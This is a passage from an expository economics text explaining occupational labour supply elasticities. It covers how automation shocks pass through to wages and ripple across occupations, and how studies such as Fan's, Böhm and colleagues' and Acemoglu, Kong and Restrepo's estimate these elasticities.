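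A more serious concern is that people also change occupation for reasons unrelated to pay or taste. If a mill closes and its operators have to take whatever work they can find, many will leave the occupation, but this is weak evidence of how operators would respond to a pay cut. Böhm and colleagues partly address this by adding moves into and out of unemployment, and their results do not change. They also find that the pattern of elasticities is stable across different periods between 1975 and 2010.

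The model keeps part of the proportionality restriction. When operators' pay falls, those who leave divide among other occupations in proportion to how many operators were already moving to each. This is much more believable than a split by occupation size, but the assumption would fail if operators who leave only because of a pay cut have different alternatives from those who would have left anyway.

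### Counting workers and counting work

Employers care about how much work gets done as well as how many people do it. If ε affects output, as it does in Carpena and Galle's model, the two can change by different amounts. When an occupation's skill price rises, it attracts people who previously did better elsewhere, and on average these entrants are less productive there than the people already in it.

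With Fréchet draws, the average productivity of the people who choose occupation o is

Γ(1 − 1/θ) W/w<sub>o</sub>

where W is an index of skill prices in all occupations, equal to X<sup>1/θ</sup> when draws are independent, and Γ(1 − 1/θ) is a constant (Γ being the gamma function). For a small occupation, W hardly changes when w<sub>o</sub> does. A 1 per cent rise in the skill price therefore raises headcount by θ per cent but lowers average productivity by 1 per cent, and effective labour rises by only θ − 1 per cent. In other words, each newcomer does on average a fraction 1 − 1/θ of the work of an existing worker. At a θ of 3.12 this is 68 per cent. As θ approaches one it falls to nothing, which is why a κ close to one stood for no mobility in Carpena and Galle's wage formula.

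If employers' demand is for effective labour, pass-through in the one-market model becomes σ/(σ + θ − 1). For the textile operators it rises from 0.30 to 1.34/3.46, or 0.39. The 30 per cent shock then lowers their skill price by 11.6 per cent instead of 9, and in the linear approximation headcount falls by 36 per cent instead of 28. The operators who leave are the less productive ones, so each departure takes away a smaller amount of effective labour, and more people have to leave before the market settles.

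Fan's main results assume that ε does not affect output. As a check, Fan recalculates them assuming that it does for everyone. Pass-through then ranges from 0.20 to 0.70 across occupations, compared with 0.20 to 0.50 in the main results. For many of the occupations most exposed to new technology, it is between 0.60 and 0.65. With independent draws, the same assumption gives a pass-through of 0.39 for every occupation. Fan therefore treats the main results as lower bounds on the wage effects.

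The increase is so large because Fan's estimate of θ is only 1.10 when productivities are correlated, so θ − 1 is just 0.10. This implies that people who enter from dissimilar occupations do on average about 9 per cent as much work as those already there, which is hard to believe of most jobs. When θ is this low, a few extremely productive people dominate the average for existing workers, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the Fréchet distribution's upper tail. The range from 0.20 to 0.70 is better read as an extreme case than as an alternative estimate.

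### Equal average pay at different skill prices

Multiplying average productivity by the skill price gives average earnings:

w<sub>o</sub> × Γ(1 − 1/θ) W/w<sub>o</sub> = Γ(1 − 1/θ) W

The occupation's own skill price cancels out, so if ε affects output, workers in every occupation earn the same on average, whatever the skill prices are. This follows from the derivation of the employment shares, where the density of a worker's best earnings was the same whichever occupation provided them.

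In the example with 100,000 operators and 100,000 packers, the skill price for operators fell by 10 per cent and about 16,300 of them left. Those who stayed were better at the work, so average productivity among operators rose by 5.9 per cent and their average earnings fell by only 4.7 per cent. The skill price for packers did not change, but the newcomers were less good at packing, so average productivity and average earnings among packers also fell by 4.7 per cent. Comparing average earnings in the two occupations would therefore show no relative effect, although every operator who stayed took a 10 per cent pay cut.

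Exactly equal average pay across occupations is specific to the Fréchet distribution, and real pay is plainly not equal. Carpena and Galle divide workers into demographic groups, and average earnings are equal across occupations only within each group. Surgeons can then earn more than cleaners on average, but only because the two occupations employ different groups of people. Even without the Fréchet distribution, the average pay of those who remain in an occupation understates the fall in the skill price whenever the less suited workers are the ones who leave.

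Fan finds evidence of this in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Comparing average pay across occupations suggests that by 2019 automation had lowered wages by about 26 per cent in occupations where machines could do every task, relative to those where they could do none. When Fan follows the same people while they stay in the same occupation, the fall is about 45 per cent. Böhm and colleagues similarly use the wage growth of people who do not switch occupations to measure changes in skill prices.

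The gap between Fan's two figures is hard to reconcile with the main version of Fan's model, in which everyone in an occupation earns the same, so it should not matter who leaves and the two methods should agree. If ε fully affected output, average pay should not have fallen relative to other occupations. In logarithms, average pay fell half as much as pay for people who stayed, which is midway between the two versions. In an appendix on pay gaps between demographic groups, Fan puts the share of workers whose ε affects output at one half. For the textile operators, that share would put pass-through between 0.30 and 0.39.

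## How does a shock to one occupation change wages in others?

The one-market calculation held wages in other occupations fixed, which is a poor assumption if most people who leave an occupation want the same few jobs. In that case, the model has to let all wages adjust together, which means replacing the single number θ with a table of elasticities that has a row and a column for each occupation.

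### From one elasticity to a table

In the table Θ, the entry in row o and column k, Θ<sub>ok</sub>, is the percentage change in the number of people in occupation o when the wage in occupation k rises by one per cent. The diagonal entries are each occupation's response to its own wage, and they are positive. The other entries, called cross-elasticities, are negative or zero because better pay in k draws people away from o. Each row shows how employment in one occupation responds to every wage in the economy, and each column shows how one wage affects employment in every occupation.

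Each row of Θ sums to zero because the sum is the effect on one occupation of a one per cent rise in all wages, which gives nobody a reason to switch. Each column sums to zero only when its entries are weighted by the size of their occupations. This weighted sum is zero because everybody in the model works, so each person who joins one occupation must leave another.

Demand in each occupation has the same form as before:

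Δ ln w<sub>o</sub> = Δd<sub>o</sub> − (1/σ) Δ ln L<sub>o</sub>

Supply now depends on every wage:

Δ ln L<sub>o</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> Θ<sub>ok</sub> Δ ln w<sub>k</sub>

Putting supply into demand and moving the wage terms to the left gives

Δ ln w<sub>o</sub> + (1/σ) Σ<sub>k</sub> Θ<sub>ok</sub> Δ ln w<sub>k</sub> = Δd<sub>o</sub>

There is one such equation for each occupation. Stacked on top of each other they read (I + Θ/σ) Δ ln w = Δd, where Δ ln w and Δd are now lists with one entry per occupation, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the one-market model we divided by 1 + θ/σ at this point. The equivalent step for a table is to multiply by its inverse:

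Δ ln w = T Δd, where T = (I + Θ/σ)<sup>−1</sup>

Fan calls T the pass-through matrix. For now, we leave out the term in Fan's full equation that changes every wage by the same percentage when total output changes.

Each row of the matrix T shows how much of the shock to each occupation passes through to one occupation's wage. The entries in a row are never negative, and they add up to one because a shock that hits all occupations equally causes no one to switch and so passes through to wages in full. The change in an occupation's wage is therefore a weighted average of the shocks to all occupations, including its own. Each column of T shows how much a shock to one occupation changes each wage.

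Switching between occupations cannot change the average wage loss. Because the total number of workers is fixed, employment changes cancel out when weighted by occupation size. The demand equations then imply that the average wage change, weighted the same way, equals the average shock.

When productivities are independent across occupations, T has a simple form. A shock to occupation k changes every other wage by (1 − p)π<sub>k</sub> times the shock, where p is the old pass-through, σ/(σ + θ), and π<sub>k</sub> is k's share of the workforce. If 100,000 textile operators work alongside ten million other people, a 30 per cent shock to the operators lowers every other wage, whether a nurse's or a shoe machine operator's, by 0.70 × 0.0099 × 30, or about 0.2 per cent, as we found earlier.

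### One shock in a four-occupation economy

We return to the economy with two pairs of occupations to see the effect of similarity between occupations. Market researchers and accountants do cognitive work, textile machine operators and shoe machine operators do manual work, and each occupation has 100,000 people. We keep σ at 1.34 and use Fan's estimate of 1.10 for θ from the model with correlated productivities. For both pairs, we set the correlation ρ to 0.77, Fan's estimate for cognitive skills. The estimate for manual skills is lower, but using one value keeps the example symmetric.

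Suppose that market researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity for moves within a pair is θ/(1 − ρ), or 4.78. Market researchers make up half of their pair, so their share of it rises by half of 4.78, or 2.39 per cent, and the accountants' share falls by as much. The cognitive pair's average pay also rises by half a per cent, which draws workers from the manual occupations. The pair holds half the workforce, so it grows by 1.10 × ½ × ½, or 0.275 per cent. Together, the two effects raise the number of market researchers by 2.67 per cent and reduce the number of accountants by 2.12 per cent. Employment in each manual occupation falls by 0.275 per cent.

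These responses make up the market researchers' column of Θ. Because the occupations are equal in size, the market researchers' row contains the same four numbers (2.67, −2.12, −0.275 and −0.275), which add up to zero. The other rows contain these numbers in a different order.

Suppose demand for market researchers falls by 10 per cent. If no other wage changed, the one-market formula would apply with an elasticity of 2.67. Pass-through would be 1.34/4.01, or 0.33, and their wage would fall by 3.3 per cent. But those who leave lower wages in the occupations they join, by about 1.8 per cent for accountants and 0.2 per cent for each group of machine operators. With worse pay elsewhere, fewer market researchers want to leave, so their own wage drops further, to 4.3 per cent below where it started. That lowers the accountants' wage again, which makes leaving even less attractive. Each further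 change is smaller, and wages settle 5.0 per cent lower for market researchers, 2.8 per cent lower for accountants and 1.1 per cent lower for each group of machine operators.

At these wages, the supply of market researchers equals the demand for them. Employers would keep the old number of market researchers only if their pay fell by 10 per cent. It falls by 5.0 per cent, so employers hire 6.7 per cent fewer, which is 1.34 times the 5.0-point difference. On the supply side, the fall in market researchers' own pay would by itself reduce their number by 13.2 per cent. Lower pay for accountants offsets 5.9 points of that reduction and lower pay for machine operators offsets 0.6, which leaves the same 6.7 per cent fall.

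The table compares this outcome with three others. In the second row, moves between any two occupations are equally easy, and θ is 3.12, Fan's estimate for that version of the model.

| Mobility | Fall in wage of market researchers | Accountants | Textile operators | Shoe operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equally easy between all four | 4.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Easier within each pair | 5.0% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
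| Perfect | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The average loss is 2.5 per cent in every row, and mobility only spreads it across occupations. With these estimates, similarity between occupations hardly affects how much market researchers lose. It mainly shifts losses from machine operators to accountants. With perfect mobility, market researchers still lose 2.5 per cent, rather than zero as in the one-market model, because they make up a quarter of this economy. In an economy with hundreds of occupations, the same mobility would reduce their loss to close to zero.

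In Fan's model, the net flow between two occupations depends on their cross-elasticity and on the gap between their wage changes. About 4,600 market researchers become accountants, and 1,050 move to each manual occupation. Around 450 accountants also move to each manual occupation, because accountants' pay has fallen more than machine operators' pay. Part of the downward pressure on machine operators' wages therefore comes from accountants, whose work the technology has not changed.

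These ripple effects make it harder to measure a technology's effect on wages. Market researchers' pay fell by 5.0 per cent, but someone who compared it with accountants' pay would find a fall of only 2.2 per cent, and someone who compared it with machine operators' pay would find 3.8 per cent. Both estimates are too low because pay fell in the comparison occupations too. The error is largest when the comparison group does similar work, even though that is the most natural group to choose.

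The common effect of higher output can hide the ripples as well. If it added 3 per cent to every wage, market researchers would lose 2.0 per cent, accountants would gain 0.2 per cent and machine operators would gain 1.9. Accountants' pay would seem unaffected by the technology, although they had missed almost all of a general rise. (If demand for accountants also fell by 10 per cent, both cognitive wages would fall by 7.7 per cent before the output effect.)

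An example with four equal occupations exaggerates how much a shock affects workers in unrelated occupations. In the German records that Böhm and colleagues use, most pairs of occupations are almost unrelated. Before multiplying by θ, the median cross-elasticity among 14,280 pairs is 0.001 in absolute value, and 90% of pairs are at or below 0.009. A few are far higher, such as 0.144 for the effect of bricklayers' pay on the number of carpenters, and 0.464 for the effect of the pay of home wardens and social work teachers on the number of nursery teachers. In this model, the larger of two linked occupations affects the smaller one more than the smaller affects the larger, because the same number of movers is a bigger percentage of the smaller occupation.

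### Why a close substitute can gain

The same matrix applies when demand rises. If employers' demand for market researchers increases by 10 per cent, market researchers' pay goes up by 5.0 per cent and accountants' pay by 2.8 per cent. Demand for accountants has not changed, but some of them leave to become market researchers. The number of accountants falls by 3.7 per cent, and employers must pay more for those who remain.

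Böhm and colleagues give this explanation for their German results. The growing occupation draws people out of its close substitute, while higher pay in the substitute attracts people from the rest of the labour market. In their estimates the outflow is always larger than the inflow, so a rise in demand for one occupation reduces employment in all the others. In the four-occupation economy, accounting loses about 4,600 people to market research and gains about 900 from the manual occupations.

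Their matrix differs slightly from T because they subtract the average shock, weighted by occupation size, before calculating the effects. Their results are therefore wage changes relative to the average. When demand for market researchers rises by 10 per cent, the average wage rises by 2.5 per cent. Relative to that average, market researchers' wages rise by 2.5 per cent and accountants' by 0.3 per cent, while those of each group of machine operators fall by 1.4 per cent.

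The sign of a ripple effect can therefore depend on whether wages are measured relative to the average. Leaving aside the common output effect, every wage moves in the same direction as the shock or doesn't move at all, but relative to the average, only the wages of close substitutes move in that direction. An occupation is a close substitute in this sense if the share of the shock it receives is larger than the shocked occupation's share of all workers. Accountants receive 28 per cent of the shock to market researchers, who are 25 per cent of the workforce, so accountants only just qualify. If moving between all four occupations were equally easy, accountants would receive 17 per cent, and their wages would fall behind the average along with those of machine operators.

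Carpena and Galle find a similar ordering in a simulation with three occupations, here called textile operators, shoe operators and everyone else. Textile and shoe operators belong to the same group and each make up 10 per cent of workers. The remaining 80 per cent form a group of their own. The only shock is a 10 per cent rise in the productivity of the textile operators' machines. The elasticity is 2.9 for moves within a group and 1.4 for moves between groups. The final-demand elasticity ψ is 1.34.

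Carpena and Galle then vary η, the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, from 1 to 3. As before, demand for textile operators rises when η is below ψ, and their wage rises most. Shoe operators' wage rises more than everyone else's because they are the most likely to move into textiles, which makes shoe operators scarcer. When η is above ψ, demand for textile operators falls, more of them move into shoe work, and the order of the wage changes reverses.

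In this simulation, textile operators' real wages fall once η reaches about 2. Everyone else gains more as η rises, because the price of cloth falls further. The result depends on the size of the occupation. When each occupation accounts for a third of spending, better machines in one of them make everybody noticeably richer, and real wages fall only if η is high and the machines improve slightly.

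Carpena and Galle also vary the two mobility elasticities. As moves within the group become perfectly easy, textile and shoe operators end up with the same wage change. If moves between groups become perfectly easy too, all three wages change equally. If the two elasticities were equal, shoe operators would see the same wage change as workers outside the group. Their wage changes differ only because Carpena and Galle assume that textile operators can enter shoe work more easily than other work.

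All these effects on other occupations come from the supply side. In the production functions of Fan and of Böhm and colleagues, a shock to one occupation changes employers' demand for the others only through total output, and by the same percentage for each. In reality, a firm that gets its market research cheaply from a machine might want more accountants to act on the results, or fewer because the machine also does some accounting. Either would add a demand shock for accountants to the 2.8 per cent fall. Böhm and colleagues note that grouping occupations on the demand side too could make employers' demand more flexible.

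### Groups of workers who compete for tasks

Ripple effects can also arise when tasks move from one group of workers to another, even if no worker moves. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) extends a 2022 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo. It divides American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. Workers cannot change groups, and firms give each task to whichever group or machine does it at the lowest cost.

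If machines take over some tasks that high-school graduates used to do, the graduates' wages fall. Firms then give them tasks that another group had been doing at only slightly lower cost. That group's wages fall too, and it in turn takes tasks from other groups.

Let λ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Let J<sub>gh</sub> be the percentage change in group g's share of tasks when group h's wage rises by one per cent. This is negative for a group's own wage and positive or zero for the wages of others. Let z<sub>g</sub> be the direct effect of technology on demand for the group, which is −10 per cent if machines take a tenth of its tasks, and let Y be total output. The change in the group's wage is

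Δ ln w<sub>g</sub> = (1/λ)(Δ ln Y + z<sub>g</sub>) + (1/λ) Σ<sub>h</sub> J<sub>gh</sub> Δ ln w<sub>h</sub>

The last term is the ripple effect. Solving for all wages together, as before, gives

Δ ln w = R (Δ ln Y + z), where R = (1/λ)(I − J/λ)<sup>−1</sup>

R is the propagation matrix. Acemoglu and colleagues write it as Θ, but here Θ already stands for the supply elasticities. R has the same structure as T, with −J in place of Θ and λ in place of σ. The extra 1/λ converts z, a change in the amount of labour firms want, into a change in the wage they would pay.

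The rows of J do not add up to zero, because when all wages rise together, firms transfer some tasks to machines and labour as a whole loses tasks. R otherwise behaves much like T. It has no negative entries, and the largest entry in each column is on the diagonal, so a shock to one group never harms another group more than the group it hits. Ripple effects also leave the average wage change the same if each group is weighted by its share of income.

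A table for 500 groups has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate one by one. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that groups compete within 96 job categories, each a combination of an industry and a broad occupation. Groups with a larger share of the pay in a category exert more pressure on the others there. They allow the strength of competition to have three parts, each with one number to estimate: one common to everyone in the category, one that depends on how similar two groups' jobs are, and one that depends on how similar the groups are in education and age.

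They estimate them from the wage changes of the 500 groups between 1980 and 2016, taking a λ of 0.5 from a study of Danish manufacturing. The wages of competing groups affect each other in both directions, so a simple comparison would mix up cause and effect. They therefore use only the part of other groups' wage changes that they can predict, mainly from automation and the arrival of new tasks. This method works only if these changes in tasks are unrelated to other influences on wages. The estimates would be wrong if, for example, weaker trade unions had lowered pay in the same groups that lost tasks to machines.

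When Acemoglu and colleagues include all three parts, similarity in education and age accounts for all the competition and the other two drop to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the occupational models, in which ripples spread between people who do similar jobs. But job similarity also has a clear effect when it is the only part included. People with similar education tend to do similar work, so the data may not separate the two well.

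Without ripple effects, the diagonal entries of R would be 1/λ, or 2, and a group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks would see its wage fall by 20 per cent before any gain from higher output. The estimated diagonal entries average 0.84, which reduces that fall to 8.4 per cent. The other entries in a row add up to about 1. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a group bears about 45 per cent of a direct shock and shifts the rest to other groups. This estimate measures pass-through between groups rather than between occupations, since a market researcher who becomes an accountant stays in the same group.

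In estimates for American automation since 1980, the ripple effects roughly halve the wage losses of the least educated workers. The estimates below include the gains from higher output.

| Effect of automation on real wages, 1980–2016 | Without ripple effects | With ripple effects |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | −16.2% | −8.1% |
| High-school graduates | −10.1% | −4.3% |

Ripple effects reduce the gains of workers with more education. Without them, some highly educated groups that automation had barely affected would have gained more than 40 per cent. With them, the average gain is 17.6 per cent for college graduates and 22.9 per cent for people with a postgraduate degree.

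Acemoglu and colleagues also work out what would happen if new machines took over only tasks done by people who did not finish high school, enough to raise productivity by 1 per cent. Those workers' wages would fall by about 22 per cent. Higher output would raise wages in all the other groups, but by only 4.3 per cent for high-school graduates, compared with 8.9 per cent for people with a postgraduate degree. The groups closest to the displaced workers would gain least because they would face the most competition from them.

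The model does not fit the evidence on total effects well, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a puzzle. If people can also choose how much to work, with an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in demand for a group should lower its wage by at most 1 per cent and its hours by at most 0.5 per cent. Ripple effects should make both falls smaller. But estimates from American data are around 1.25 per cent for wages and 1.4 per cent for hours. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's assumption that labour markets are competitive. If some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, automation can take away that premium as well as their tasks, and their pay can fall by more than supply and demand alone would imply.

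## How elastic is labour supply to occupations in the data?

Employment and wages in an occupation both change for reasons other than workers responding to pay. An estimate of the supply elasticity therefore depends on which changes a study compares and what it counts as the wage.

### Separating demand from supply

Suppose the number of textile machine operators falls by 10 per cent. If the mills wanted fewer operators, the wage fell too, and dividing the percentage fall in employment by the percentage fall in the wage gives the supply elasticity. If instead young people lost interest in factory work, operators became scarce and their wage rose. The ratio is then negative and equals −σ, which measures how employers respond to wages, not how workers do.

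Usually both happen at once. We can add a supply shock s to the one-market model, meaning a percentage change in the number of operators at an unchanged wage. Supply becomes Δ ln L = θ Δ ln w + s, and solving it together with the demand equation gives

Δ ln w = (σΔd − s)/(σ + θ)

Δ ln L = σ(θΔd + s)/(σ + θ)

We can plot employment changes against wage changes across occupations. If supply and demand shocks are unrelated, the slope of the best-fitting line is a weighted average of θ and −σ. The more the supply shocks vary, the more weight falls on −σ. With θ = 3.12 and σ = 1.34, equal weights would give a slope of 0.89, less than a third of the true supply elasticity.

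Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, a variable related to the demand shocks but not to the supply shocks. One candidate is the share of an occupation's tasks that machines can do. Economists then use only the wage and employment changes that the instrument predicts. The supply shock drops out of both equations, and the ratio of the two predicted changes is θ. But nobody observes the supply shocks, so no test can prove that an instrument is unrelated to them.

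### Which wage to measure

Workers respond to the skill price, which average pay tracks poorly. Fan's two figures for American automation, a fall of about 26 per cent in average pay and 45 per cent for people who stayed in their occupation, correspond to 30 and 60 log points. (A log point is a change of 0.01 in a natural logarithm, or roughly 1 per cent when changes are small.)

The figures come from three versions of a regression that relates workers' wages in each year to the exposure of their occupation. The first version, which gives the 30 log points, controls for each occupation's permanent wage level but not each worker's, so a change in who works in an occupation looks like a change in its pay. The second also controls for each worker's permanent wage level, and its estimates fall between those of the other two. The third, which gives the 60 log points, controls for a separate wage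 level for each worker in each occupation, so it compares workers only with themselves at other times in the same occupation.

The choice between average pay and the skill price has a large effect on the estimated elasticity. If average pay understated the fall in the skill price by half throughout the period, using it would give a θ of about 6.2 instead of 3.12, and pass-through of 0.18 instead of 0.30. Workers would look more mobile than they are because the same movement between occupations would be matched to a smaller fall in wages.

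Following the same workers also has a weakness, because pay rises faster with experience in some occupations than in others. If it rises faster in occupations that machines cannot take over, the comparison could make this look like a falling skill price in the others. Fan has a good answer, which is that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations did not diverge before 1985. A constant difference in pay growth would have made them diverge in those years too.

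Böhm and colleagues measure wage changes by the yearly wage growth of people who stay in their occupation. For physicians and pharmacists, this was more than five log points a year between 1985 and 2010. Over 25 years, that would more than triple the pay for the same work, so much of the growth is probably career progression. If pay rises fastest with experience in the occupations for which demand grew, the measure exaggerates the wage changes and makes supply look less elastic than it is. They also use a measure close to Fan's third version, with a separate level for each worker in each occupation, and report that their results hold.

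### American automation since 1980

Fan combines the wage estimates with employment in 306 occupations, from the US census for 1980 and 2000 and a similar survey for 2010. Fan multiplies each occupation's exposure by the estimated wage effect of exposure to get the wage change due to automation, then estimates the elasticities that make the model best reproduce later employment, separately for eight groups of workers defined by race and gender. Exposure serves as the instrument because only wage changes related to exposure enter the calculation.

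With a single elasticity, the best fit for 1980 to 2000 is 3.12, with a standard error of 0.20. (The true value should lie within about two standard errors of an estimate, if the model is right.)

The version with correlated productivities needs a measure of how similar occupations are. Fan takes about 200 descriptions of each occupation's requirements from O*NET, a US government database, and condenses them into cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. Each skill has its own correlation ρ. The eight groups help to identify these correlations because they faced the same wage changes but started out in different occupations, so their employment should have responded differently. Standard errors in the table are in brackets.

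| | All workers, 1980–2000 | All workers, 1980–2010 | White men and women, 1980–2000 | White women, 1980–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, single elasticity | 3.12 (0.20) | 2.85 (0.20) | – | – |
| θ, across skills | 1.10 (0.23) | 1.02 (0.50) | 1.07 (0.47) | 2.29 (2.08) |
| ρ, cognitive | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.17) | 0.78 (0.09) | 0.65 (0.36) |
| ρ, interpersonal | 0.75 (0.13) | 0.72 (0.19) | 0.77 (0.14) | 0.62 (0.41) |
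| ρ, manual | 0.48 (0.18) | 0.44 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.39 (0.44) |

The estimates in the first column imply an elasticity for moves within a skill, θ/(1 − ρ), of 4.8 for cognitive, 4.4 for interpersonal and 2.1 for manual skill. These figures are uncertain because, when ρ is high, a small change in it changes θ/(1 − ρ) a lot. With θ held at 1.10, moving the cognitive ρ by one standard error in either direction gives an elasticity between 3.1 and 11. The same exercise for manual skill gives 1.6 to 3.2. Cognitive skills probably transfer more easily than manual ones, but we can't tell from these estimates by how much.

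A typical manual occupation does not have an elasticity of 2.1 either, because most occupations draw on several skills. The elasticity of a small occupation is an average of the three figures, weighted by how many of its workers rely on each skill. Fan's measure puts textile machine operators at 52 per cent cognitive, 47 per cent manual and 1 per cent interpersonal. It seems odd that running a loom counts as mainly cognitive work, but this is partly because Fan weights each skill by the share of the variation in the O*NET data that it accounts for, which is 36 per cent for cognitive skill and 15 per cent for manual.

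Fan concludes that about two thirds of the substitution between occupations takes place within skills. This share is the proportional drop from a parameter of 3.12 in one model to 1.10 in another, not a share of the moves people made.

The estimates for white women are very imprecise. Their elasticity is 2.29 with a standard error of 2.08, which is compatible with almost no mobility across skills or a great deal. For 1980 to 2010 it is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.80. Fan offers two reasons for the imprecision. The evidence on moves across skills comes mainly from men, who were concentrated in manual occupations, and many women took paid work for the first time in these decades, so they could choose any occupation without having to leave one. The model doesn't capture women's entry into paid work because it assumes a fixed workforce. The cross-skill estimate of 1.10 for all workers therefore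 largely reflects men's mobility.

The evidence for very low mobility between dissimilar occupations also depends on Fan's use of a continuous skill measure to judge similarity. When Fan instead sorts occupations into fixed groups, either by broad sector or by main skill, most of the correlations within groups are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the elasticity between groups is 2.05 to 2.67. Fan reasonably takes this as a reason to prefer the continuous measure, since most occupations mix skills.

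The main assumption is that exposure to automation is unrelated to supply shocks. Fan defends it by pointing out that wages and employment both fell in exposed occupations, whereas wages would have risen if workers had simply lost interest in those jobs. This shows that demand shocks were larger than supply shocks, but not that there were no supply shocks. Americans became much better educated over these decades. If this made fewer of them willing to operate machines at any given wage, employment fell by more than the lower wage alone would have caused, and the estimate of 3.12 is too high.

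### Job moves in West Germany

In the model of Böhm and colleagues, job moves supply every d<sub>jk</sub>, the relative response of employment in occupation j to the wage in occupation k. That leaves only θ to estimate. The supply equation is

Δ ln L<sub>j</sub> = θ Σ<sub>k</sub> d<sub>jk</sub> Δ ln w<sub>k</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>

For each occupation, the sum combines all the relevant wage changes into one number, and θ is the slope of employment growth against that number.

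Their data are a 2 per cent sample of German social security records, restricted to West German men aged 25 to 59 in full-time work. This leaves about 600,000 people in 120 occupations. The records exclude the self-employed and civil servants. The d<sub>jk</sub> come from moves between occupations from 1975 to 1984, and θ comes from changes in wages and employment from 1985 to 2010.

Böhm and colleagues use each occupation's initial mix of tasks as an instrument to predict wage changes. They measure this mix with surveys from 1979 and the mid-1980s that asked workers what they did in their jobs. Demand fell in the following decades for occupations with many routine and manual tasks and few analytical ones. The resulting estimate of θ is 4.78, with a standard error of 1.30.

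A second estimate of θ is based on how much the share of workers moving from i to j (relative to the share staying in i) rose when pay in j rose relative to pay in i. The result, 4.03, is close to the main estimate but adds little confirmation because its standard error is so large (2.54).

An occupation's own-elasticity is θd<sub>jj</sub>. The average of d<sub>jj</sub> is 0.43, which makes the average own-elasticity about 2.1.

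| Rank among 120 occupations | Occupation | d<sub>jj</sub> | Own-elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Physicians and pharmacists | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 10th percentile | Health or property insurance specialists | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Median | Plasterers | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 90th percentile | Salespersons | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Highest | Nursery teachers and child nurses | 0.80 | 3.8 |

The ranking of occupations is more reliable than the level of the elasticities. The 95 per cent confidence interval for θ runs from 2.2 to 7.3, which puts the average own-elasticity between 1.0 and 3.2. The top of the ranking also needs caution, because few men worked as nursery teachers or as medical receptionists, who come second. The figures for these two jobs therefore describe an unusual minority of the people in them.

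Other information about the occupations supports the ranking. Supply is less elastic where more workers have degrees, where the work is more analytical, and where entry requires a certificate or the law regulates who may practise. Pairs of occupations with different tasks are also poorer substitutes. The relationship with task distance is far from exact, as expected, because two jobs can involve similar tasks even though one requires a licensing exam. Job moves reflect both task differences and licensing barriers, while a skill measure like Fan's reflects only task differences.

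The estimate of θ also depends on whether the regression includes wages in other occupations. Without an instrument, Böhm and colleagues get 1.59 using only each occupation's own wage and 4.15 when they add the wages of competing occupations. Wages in closely substitutable occupations tended to move together over this period, so when workers' pay fell, pay in their best alternatives often fell too. A regression that omits those alternatives therefore understates how willing workers are to move.

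### Do the German elasticities reflect only the size of occupations?

The cross-elasticities provide a further test of Fan's criticism that the German elasticities differ only because employment shares do. For two different occupations j and k, Böhm and colleagues show that

−d<sub>jk</sub> = π<sub>k</sub>(1 + C<sub>jk</sub>)

where π<sub>k</sub> is k's share of all workers. C<sub>jk</sub> is the covariance, across starting occupations, between the flow of workers into j and the flow into k, after dividing each flow by the size of its destination. It is positive if j and k recruit from the same places. If workers moved to every occupation in proportion to its size, whatever their starting point, C<sub>jk</sub> would be zero and only the employment share would remain.

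The own-elasticities are far too low for that, and the cross-elasticities do not fit either. The largest cross-elasticity, the effect of home wardens' pay on the number of nursery teachers, would require 46 per cent of German men to be home wardens and social work teachers. The differences between occupations come almost entirely from which occupations workers move between.

Böhm and colleagues test whether the pattern of past moves helps predict responses to pay by splitting the predicted employment change into three parts. The first is the effect of an occupation's own wage if every occupation had the average own-elasticity. The second is the correction for its particular own-elasticity, and the third is the effect of wages elsewhere. If the model is right, all three should have the same coefficient, θ. If the differences in elasticity were spurious, the second and third should have coefficients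 near zero. The estimates are 4.09, 4.07 and 4.02, with standard errors of 0.89, 1.00 and 1.33. These regressions use no instrument, so the level of θ may be off, but the close agreement is strong evidence that past moves contain real information about substitution between occupations.

Fan's criticism still applies in a narrower form, because the German model keeps the proportionality restriction for people who start in the same occupation. Fan's model avoids this restriction by allowing correlated productivities. But it has no starting occupations, so a doctor and a plumber face the same barriers to becoming a pharmacist, apart from differences in their productivity.

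### American workers by age

Carpena and Galle divide American private-sector employees aged 24 to 60 into 270 groups by gender, education, age and region, and look at the share of each group working in each of nine broad occupations in 2000 and 2007. This approach avoids measuring occupational wages.

The simplest version of their model has a single elasticity κ, which plays the same role as θ for the number of workers. The share of group g in occupation o depends on the skill price there relative to what the group can earn overall, so

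Δ ln π<sub>go</sub> = κ(Δ ln w<sub>o</sub> − Δ ln i<sub>g</sub>)

where i<sub>g</sub> is the group's average income. Any two groups in the same occupation face the same w<sub>o</sub>, so it cancels when we compare them.

Suppose one group works mostly in factories and another mostly in offices, and factory pay falls. The factory group's average income drops by 2 per cent relative to the office group's. Pay in sales is the same for both, but it now looks better to the factory group. If the share of the factory group working in sales grows by 6 per cent relative to the office group's share, κ is 3.

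The full model distinguishes moves within the routine or non-routine group of occupations from moves between the two. Ordinary regressions give implausibly high elasticities, 217 for moves within a group and 17 for moves between them. This is because when a group of workers becomes more productive in an occupation, its income and the share of its members working there rise together, which hides the negative relationship that the method relies on.

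The instruments combine each group's occupations in 2000 with the national growth of those occupations. They are valid if groups that started out in different occupations would otherwise have had the same productivity growth. As a check, Carpena and Galle find that groups with favourable values of the instruments did not have faster income growth in the 1990s.

| Workers | Within routine or non-routine occupations | Between the two |
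|---|---|---|
| All | 5.27 (3.10) | 3.40 (1.13) |
| Under 33 | 4.74 (2.56) | 5.38 (2.13) |
| 33 to 46 | 3.55 (2.96) | 3.02 (1.99) |
| Over 46 | 2.90 (1.34) | 1.40 (0.36) |

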